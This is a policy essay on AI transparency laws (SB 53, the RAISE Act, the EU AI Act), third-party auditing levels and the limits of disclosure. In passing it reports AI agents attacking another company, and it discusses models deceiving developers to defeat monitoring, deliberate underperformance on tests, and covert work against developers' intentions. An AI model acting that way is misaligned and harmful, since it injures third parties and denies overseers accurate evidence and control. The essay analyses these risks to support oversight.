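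SB 53's deadline for the report is clearer. Google excused its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release experimental. Under SB 53, a developer can delay the report if it gives outsiders a model mainly for development or evaluation, but that exception would be hard to apply to a product that anyone can use.

Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This should let readers see many omissions they would otherwise miss, but only of information that the law requires.

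### What only California's officials see

Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries partly address outsiders' lack of information about unreleased models, but they are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office has no duty to verify them.

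Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From 2027, the office will publish an annual report with anonymised totals.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and death or injury caused by stolen weights or a loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

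The law may not have required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on another company in July 2026. An autonomous cyberattack that injures nobody qualifies as a catastrophe only if it causes more than $1 billion in damage. Below that threshold, the attack would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes, which is open to dispute. If it did count, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to tell the state. It announced the incident publicly on 21 July, the day after it found that its agents were probably responsible.

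If the Medicare portal incident qualified at all, the 15 days would likewise run from the date OpenAI discovered the access, and the report would also go to California. The law allows officials to pass reports to the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments.

SB 53 also forbids retaliation against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with authority over the matter. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence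 that it would have dismissed her anyway.

These whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who noticed that staff had used a model too early might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The protections also don't cover disclosures to journalists.

Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that could incur one.

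### New York: the RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The codified version (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendment to New York's RAISE Act brought the law close to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it adopted the same $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amendment, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definitions of a frontier model and a critical safety incident, and requires developers to publish much the same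 documents. It applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, but exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

New York's law differs in some important ways. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, which might discourage the vaguest frameworks. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so, so it can't postpone the deadline until it completes an investigation. The state must approve the schedule if a developer wants to report on internal use less often than every three months.

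Large developers must also file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew it at least every two years. The statement names their contacts and main owners, including anyone who owns 5% or more of a privately held company. The developers share the office's running costs. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and it can consider additional reporting requirements, so New York could require more disclosure without passing another law.

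The New York act has no whistleblower section. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts included whistleblower protections and third-party audits.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's disclosure duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and have no revenue threshold. Article 53 of the AI Act requires a provider, the company that puts a model on the market, to keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results. National authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request this documentation. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, and have a copyright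 policy.

Providers of the most advanced models, which the EU describes as posing systemic risk, have further duties. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists notifying the Commission, assessing and mitigating risks, and reporting incidents.

A provider that releases a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about its architecture and use, doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies unless the model poses systemic risk. This exemption partly treats open release as a substitute for transparency. Anyone can test the released model, but the weights don't reveal how the developer chose the training data or how much energy the developer used. The provider must still publish the training-data summary, which gives some information that people can't get by downloading the model.

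A voluntary Code of Practice gives providers one way to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* commits companies that sign it to keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after a model reaches the market. Signatories normally have to answer within 14 days if a company building on the model needs more information to understand it or to comply with the act. They need only consider making the documentation public.

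### One form, several audiences

The code's *Model Documentation Form* shows how a law can require developers to disclose different information to different audiences. Each item has boxes that mark whether it is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers (companies that build a system on the model).

The AI Office can request a model's number of parameters to at least two significant figures, while national authorities and downstream providers get only a range, such as 50 to 100 billion. The AI Office also gets the amount of computation used in training to at least two significant figures. National authorities get only the order of magnitude, and downstream providers don't get this information at all. A company that wants to put a model in its product rarely needs the exact amount of computation, but a rival posing as a customer might find it useful.

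Other items go only to downstream providers, such as the list of hardware and software they need to run the model, which an official would have little use for.

The division is less convincing for bias. Suppose a company is building a tool to screen job applicants. The form entitles it to be told what types of data are in the training set and how the developer processed them, but not how the developer looked for biases in the data, which regulators can ask about. The company could request more information under the 14-day rule, but would first have to realise that it needed more.

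Regulators don't receive the completed form automatically either. The AI Office has to request it, stating the legal basis and purpose, and can ask only for items strictly necessary for its work. National authorities have to go through the AI Office, and everything regulators receive is confidential.

The form does not list the public as a recipient of the information, so a novelist who wants to know whether a company trained on her books has to rely on the separate public summary, which may describe the sources without naming individual books.

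### The three laws compared

| Law | What must developers disclose? | To whom? | When? | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Risk framework and transparency report | The public | Framework changes within 30 days; report by release | No routine check; the Attorney General can sue |
| SB 53 | Assessments of risk from internal use; critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Assessments every three months by default; incidents within 15 days | The office must review incident reports |
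| RAISE Act | Risk framework and transparency report | The public | As in California, from January 2027 | No routine check; the Attorney General can sue |
| RAISE Act | Assessments of risk from internal use; critical safety incidents; main owners | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Assessments every three months by default; incidents within 72 hours; owners at least every two years | The office must review incident reports |
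| EU AI Act | Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities | On request | The AI Office can, if it asks |
| EU AI Act | Information on capabilities and limitations | Companies that build on the model | Under the code, extra information normally within 14 days of a request | The companies can compare it with the model's performance |
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | The public | Since August 2025 for new models; by August 2027 for older ones | The Commission can |

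Like the EU, California requires information about training data. The summary at the front of SB 53 describes a separate state law that requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about the data they used.

### What the laws leave out

None of the three laws requires a developer to explain the computation inside its model. No developer could meet such a duty at present, because nobody can fully explain a large model. Developers could meet a narrower duty, such as reporting what interpretability research they did before release.

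The laws also don't require developers to show anyone a model's chain of thought, or to keep it legible or faithful. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight, and the developer might describe its monitoring there. But it wouldn't breach the law by then training a model whose reasoning was much harder to monitor, unless its framework ruled that out.

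These laws don't require any developer to release its model weights or the training data itself. The American laws mostly require what Heald calls procedural transparency about safety decisions. A company must describe how it reviews risks before a release, but it doesn't have to publish staff objections or managers' reasons for overruling them. It must list a model's intended uses, which reveal very little about how the model should behave, but it doesn't have to publish anything like OpenAI's Model Spec.

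### Compliance so far

The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but early compliance among the largest developers was poor. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that they could find no summaries from leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about training data in other documents, but these fell far short of the Commission's template.

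Of the five summaries the researchers found, four passed their assessment. The summary for the Swiss model Apertus got top marks, and the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. Five is a small sample, and developers who publish early are probably keener on transparency than most. Still, the results show that small teams can write an adequate summary, so OpenAI or Google can hardly claim they lack the staff to do so. They may be more worried about copyright lawsuits or what competitors would learn.

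According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers have until August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply. Newer models had no grace period, but the Commission couldn't enforce the duty until August 2026, and Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that companies took advantage of this. Their findings show how large developers behaved when they had a legal duty but faced no penalty. The Commission can now demand information and penalise providers, which makes a missing summary much riskier.

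In California's most prominent case, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* identifies the statute as the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither report mentions a claim under SB 53, the state's transparency law, so the case isn't clear evidence that California has begun to enforce that law.

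California's suit against OpenAI is partly about disclosure. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety deceptive and alleges that its lack of transparency has hidden the full extent of its violations. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. Both could be partly right, because a thorough report after an accident doesn't show that earlier assurances were true.

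Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's business practices and make the company give up any profits from the risky ones. That could cost OpenAI far more than a $1 million penalty, so older laws against deceiving the public may be a stronger deterrent than SB 53.

### Do the laws ask too little?

According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53's backers addressed opposition by raising the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. As a result, the state mostly relies on companies to describe their own conduct accurately.

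Defenders can fairly justify SB 53 as a first step, because an enforceable duty to tell the truth is a large improvement on voluntary promises. Before the law, a company that ignored its own framework risked mainly bad publicity. The law also provides for annual recommendations on its definitions, and the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies might need regulation later. These points are less persuasive as reasons to stop there, because an official who reads only a company's summary is unlikely to notice if it is false unless an employee comes forward.

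The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* argues that disclosure should cover the aspects of development that most affect the real world, many of which concern data. The code's form covers data in some detail, but developers give their answers mainly to officials, and only if the officials ask.

### Do they ask too much?

Industry groups object mainly to having to follow many different state laws. The trade association CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions, and because it covers state AI laws in general, it doesn't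 show what SB 53 costs.

At a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, made a better argument, which was that states might define AI products differently and that small businesses would find inconsistent rules especially expensive. This is a problem for AI regulation as a whole, but much less so for frontier disclosure. California and New York use the same definitions, exempt smaller companies from the expensive duties, and accept a system card that most large developers would publish anyway. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will normally meet California's 15-day deadline too.

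The burden could grow if a dozen states copied the idea but changed the details. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, said in the same debate that he would reintroduce a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He argued that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on.

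### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, but as of early December 2026 it had not done so for SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge such laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these executive measures is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the agency can pre-empt state law.

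As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, the main bill in Congress, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act deals with these topics, though courts might have to decide whether obligations already in force count as new.

In November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed turning it into a minimum standard, so that states could keep laws that protect people more. That seems the better approach, because companies would get a common baseline and New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. But someone would have to decide which law is more protective, which is hard when one requires more public reporting and another gives employees stronger rights.

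Politics has also shifted in the states' favour. The National Governors Association wants Congress to handle national and international risks while states keep their authority to protect consumers, workers and children (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but it is still unclear what they will do about AI. If Congress passes a law that conflicts with SB 53, the conflicting parts of SB 53 will lapse under the state law's own terms.

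## Checking disclosures: audits and access for outsiders

Disclosure makes information available, while verification establishes whether it is true. Either can happen without the other. Anthropic's published system card for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, at first misstated which puzzles the company had used in training. Conversely, an inspector can verify a claim about a company's training records by reading them, even if they stay confidential.

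The philosopher Onora O'Neill observed in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, that trust seemed to have receded as transparency advanced. She argued that transparency reduces secrecy, but the real damage to trust comes from deception. An institution can publish far more and still deceive people. It may also publish more than readers can sort through, or write more evasively because it knows everything will be public. O'Neill argued that people need to be able to assess the information they get, by finding out who is making a claim and testing it.

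Most readers of a system card cannot test its claims themselves. They have to rely on an expert who can, and they need some way to judge that expert.

### Claims that outsiders can test

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) gave the first broad account of how AI developers could make their claims checkable. It defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that people can assess, using evidence and arguments, for how likely it is to be true. "An outside team tested this model for eight weeks before release" meets that definition, while "we take safety seriously" is too vague. The report compares AI with air travel, where passengers rely on laws, technical norms and institutions rather than a manufacturer's publicity about safety.

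It recommends ten mechanisms:

- **Institutions:** outside audits, red teams (people who attack a system to find its flaws), rewards for reporting bias and safety problems, and sharing information about incidents.
- **Software:** audit trails that record how a system was developed and used, interpretability research, and machine-learning methods that protect private data.
- **Hardware:** secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and funding for academics' computing so that they can check industry's claims.

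Several of these mechanisms support one another. For example, precisely measuring computing power could help an auditor notice a training run that a company hadn't mentioned. Brundage and colleagues accepted that some important claims can't be verified, and that public authorities also need to give developers better incentives. They favoured outside auditors with privileged access to private information, but recommended only that a task force study how to conduct and pay for such audits. Six years later, how to pay for them is still unresolved.

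### What each kind of access allows

An auditor's conclusions depend heavily on what the developer lets her examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access.

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to the system and read its outputs. She can prove a failure exists by producing it, but she can't prove that none exists, because there are too many possible inputs to try. She also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens.

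White-box access includes the weights, the activations and the ability to train the model further. Auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, which is often much more efficient than guessing. They can also fine-tune the model on a few harmful examples to see whether this restores abilities that safety training suppressed, which indicates what a thief could do with stolen weights.

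Interpretability methods may give an auditor evidence about inputs she hasn't tried. Casper and colleagues use the example of a model that might flatter users according to their politics. If a classifier couldn't tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than a set of conversations in which it didn't appear. It still wouldn't be proof, because the classifier might have missed information that the model uses.

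Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to documents, code, training data, internal test results and technical help from staff. This access lets an auditor trace a problem to the decision behind it, or discover that a company published the results of only four of the five tests it ran. An auditor with only the model's weights could do neither. To check whether a company followed its own safety framework, an auditor needs the company's records and staff more than the model's activations.

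*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It works on any kind of AI system, shows how the system responds, and carries less risk of a leak. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument. Black-box tests are probably enough to estimate how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but they are weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues also conclude that readers can't interpret an audit properly unless they know the auditor's access and methods.

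### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) build on these ideas to propose an auditing profession. They define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep, secure access to non-public information, so a researcher who tests only the product customers use isn't conducting an audit in this sense.

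The paper recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can give a misleading picture of the developer. An auditor might approve the best-known model and never see an internal version with fewer safeguards. The company might also change a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the audit.

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far they can rely on an audit. Its cost estimates are very rough, and its dates for the two highest levels depend on serious investment beginning soon.

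| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | Feasible when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, safety cases, decision records, interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
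| AAL-3: high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

### One claim at each level

Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5.5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold for chemical and biological weapons shows what the levels would add.

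At AAL-1, an auditor would spend a few weeks running her own private tests on versions of the model with the safety filters switched off. She would also read some internal documents and interview a few key staff. She might find no evidence that the model could replace rare expert talent. That result would improve on the system card, because Anthropic wouldn't have chosen the tests. But she would have to trust much of the company's account, and she could miss an ability that takes great skill to elicit.

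An AAL-2 audit would rely much less on the company's word. The auditor would repeat a sample of Anthropic's tests, look for signs that the model had deliberately underperformed, and ask the people involved how they reached their decision. She could find out whether the company had left out less favourable results and whether the model it tested was the one customers were using. She could still miss a problem in something she hadn't sampled, and would probably miss a careful attempt to deceive her.

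An AAL-3 audit would cover every model at the company, including any internal version of Opus 5.5 with fewer safeguards or extra training in biology. Auditors would monitor changes over several years, and their certification would lapse if the model changed materially. They could detect most concealment, but they would still assume that their monitoring equipment worked as intended.

At AAL-4, auditors would assume that the company might be trying to cheat. Several independent teams would look for hidden training runs using hardware checks and secure logs, inspect sites without warning, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. In the paper, this level is intended for international agreements, such as one between the United States and China. Such an audit would be excessive for a routine release, but governments might reasonably demand it before relying on a rival's promise not to build something.

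Even the highest level wouldn't supply the missing pass mark for CB-2. Auditors might confirm that every test happened as described and still be unable to say what result would have counted as crossing CB-2. They could at least report whether the company had set a pass mark internally.

### What has begun

*Frontier AI Auditing* judged that, as of December 2025, auditing of the kind it proposes didn't yet exist. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They usually examined a model at one point in time, looked little at the company behind it, and worked under confidential contracts. The paper nevertheless counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits, so its judgment applies to general practice, with a few early exceptions.

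On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* points out that the accord doesn't specify how to conduct the reviews. A company could presumably keep its promise with a review well short of AAL-1.

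On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the METR team has six people, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave them company hardware and a place to work, and can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

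The most substantial published result comes from a separate project that began earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

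Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The terms let METR disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The public can therefore read what independent experts concluded from confidential data, but can't check how they reached that conclusion. According to Infobae, METR conceded that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

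Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing what drives the acceleration could help other developers go faster. Bostrom has the same worry about disclosing methods, and it is a serious one. But the more a company redacts, the more the report's credibility depends on the evaluator's reputation.

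### What OpenAI promised and what it agreed to

OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will examine whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

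These projects are useful, but they give less access than Altman promised. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, though it agreed not to withhold it merely for being unfavourable. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee the company hasn't approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages.

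OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, because evaluators who examine an agreed list of claims may check them thoroughly but are unlikely to find problems outside it. By late November, OpenAI had signed the agreements, but the reports had not yet come out.

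State legislation could make outside checks depend less on a company's goodwill. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. How much an annual audit reveals will depend on its depth and timing. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an AAL-1 conclusion soon goes out of date, so customers might learn little from an audit every January about a model released in November. A registry would help people find out who an auditor is, but how well it indicated competence would depend on the conditions for joining.

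### Who pays, and who decides what to publish

An auditor who needs a company's money has a reason to please it. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR avoids part of this problem by relying on donations. It takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

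Companies already pay their own financial auditors, so the arrangement isn't hopeless, but *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. It recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. A levy seems the most promising way to do this. New York already makes large developers share the costs of its new oversight office, and a similar levy could pay auditors without letting each company choose its own.

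Evaluators funded by donations still depend on companies for access. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research, in their work on the Hugging Face attack, took into account the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators when they made some drafting and redaction decisions. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less to fear from publishing an unwelcome finding.

Companies can also use confidentiality terms to control evaluators. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. But it reserves the right to approve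 reports by new firms, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's pledge. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the full text, and that evaluators can disclose major redactions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests protecting sensitive information by giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and publishing only a summary or redacted version. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may do. A company with something to hide would then have less to gain from secrecy.

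Evaluators also need enough time and candid employees. The Hugging Face investigation was supposed to last two days but took six, and a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, including Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought. Balesni and Korbak believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the employees broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and when staff are afraid, interviews that reveal no problems are poor evidence that a company has none.

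### Keeping the weights secure

Companies worry that auditors could leak model weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that the weights needn't leave the developer's servers. An auditor could send in programs to run on the model, or work in a secure room at the company under a confidentiality agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency already employs more than 300 nuclear inspectors who work on site. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to carry know-how to a rival, because AI companies regularly hire from one another.

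The technology for remote access is less mature. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a trial in which Anthropic and AISI used secure hardware to protect both the company's model and the evaluator's tests, but the trial involved only small systems that weren't in commercial use. On-site access is easier to arrange, as METR's team at Anthropic shows.

Security measures can weaken an audit. If a company can watch an auditor's tests, it can prepare for them next time. One proposal in the talks that Reuters describes would have had employees watch embedded evaluators as they worked. That might prevent leaks, but it would also show the company what the evaluators were looking for, and might discourage other employees from talking to them.

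## Does transparency make AI safer? The argument and its objections

People who call for more transparency in AI usually expect it to make AI safer, but they rarely spell out how. The argument needs at least five premises:

1. Disclosure gives outsiders true and relevant information.
2. They can understand it.
3. It lets them tell safe conduct from unsafe conduct.
4. Someone who is able to change the conduct acts on it.
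5. The harm done by disclosing the information is smaller than the gain.

Premises 1 to 4 form a chain, so if any one of them fails, a disclosure may have no effect on safety. A company might also behave better in advance because it expects outsiders to object, but only if it believes they would notice and could do something about it.

### Ten limitations

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018) criticises the assumption that seeing into a system is enough to understand and govern it. The article is about algorithms such as those that choose advertisements or label photographs. It lists ten limitations of transparency. Ananny and Crawford don't use the five premises, but each limitation counts mainly against one of them.

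| Limitation | What it means | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | An organisation can release so much material that nobody finds the important part | 1: true and relevant information |
| Timing | A disclosure describes a system at one moment, and the system then changes | 1: true and relevant information |
| Seeing without understanding | Looking at the parts of a system doesn't show how it behaves | 2: understanding |
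| Technical limits | Even a system's engineers may be unable to explain it | 2: understanding |
| Professional boundaries | Experts protect their authority by controlling what others see | 3: telling safe from unsafe |
| Trust | Disclosure doesn't reliably lead people to trust an organisation | 3: telling safe from unsafe |
| Power | Exposure does little to an organisation that can afford to ignore it | 4: action |
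| Burden on individuals | Each person has to find, interpret and use the information alone | 4: action |
| Harm | Disclosure can invade privacy or expose vulnerable people | 5: harm and gain |
| False choices | People argue as if the only options were total secrecy and total openness | 5: harm and gain |

Trust is the hardest of these to match to a premise. It belongs with premise 3 because people may trust an organisation based on how clear its disclosures seem, which is a poor guide to how safely it behaves.

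Most of the ten limitations of transparency that Ananny and Crawford list describe what can go wrong. They establish the paper's conclusion that transparency isn't enough to hold a developer to account, but they don't establish that it usually fails. Ananny and Crawford propose examining how people, companies and software work together, instead of only looking inside the software.

### Getting true and relevant information

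A company that writes its own disclosures can leave out the bad news. Some economists have argued that this matters less than it seems, because people infer bad news when a company stays silent. If restaurants can choose whether to post their hygiene grades, the cleanest will post theirs, and customers will assume that the others are worse. The cleanest of the remaining restaurants then have a reason to post too, and so on until only the dirtiest stay silent. In theory, voluntary disclosure therefore reveals as much as a legal duty to disclose would, provided that anyone can verify the information at no cost.

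It works much less well in practice. Maricopa County in Arizona adopted voluntary restaurant grade cards in 2011, and Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade posted online. Those restaurants could easily prove their grades, because the grades came from official inspections. An AI developer's claims about its model are much harder to verify, so customers have even less reason to read silence as an admission. The premise is most likely to hold when a law requires the disclosure and an auditor can check it.

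### Understanding it

In 2015, Google's photo app labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Ananny and Crawford report that engineers of such systems couldn't say precisely where the problem arose, even with total access to the design. If the people who built a system can't explain its failures, publishing the design will hardly help outsiders explain them. Ananny and Crawford also cite education research suggesting that people learn how a complex system works by experimenting with it. That is a reason to let researchers run and alter a model as well as read about it.

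But a disclosure can benefit everyone even if only some people understand it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that most people don't know how encryption works, yet they can shop online fairly safely because experts have examined the methods and engineers have built them into ordinary devices. Certification, regulation and academic review play a similar role in other fields. The premise therefore requires only that some people can understand the information and that others have reason to trust them.

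This reply is convincing for test results and company records, which specialists can read, but much less so for a large model's internal computation, which no specialist fully understands.

### Telling safe from unsafe

Judging how risky a model is can be difficult even for a developer with complete access to it. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Its models pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

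If Anthropic can't tell whether its model has crossed a threshold, a member of the public reading a summary of the tests can't either. A company could also exploit the ambiguity. Ananny and Crawford recall that tobacco companies used public scientific information to keep producing other explanations for the effects of smoking. Anthropic says it instead applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure.

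Hall and colleagues suggest a partial answer from computer security. Security engineers write threat models, which state what a system protects, against whom, under what conditions, and what it doesn't protect against. Hall and colleagues find that AI researchers have paid less attention to stating what a system does not guarantee. A developer might state, for example, that its filters should stop a person with basic training who uses the public chatbot, but not a government that has stolen the model's weights. Outsiders could test that claim much more easily than an assurance that the model is "safe".

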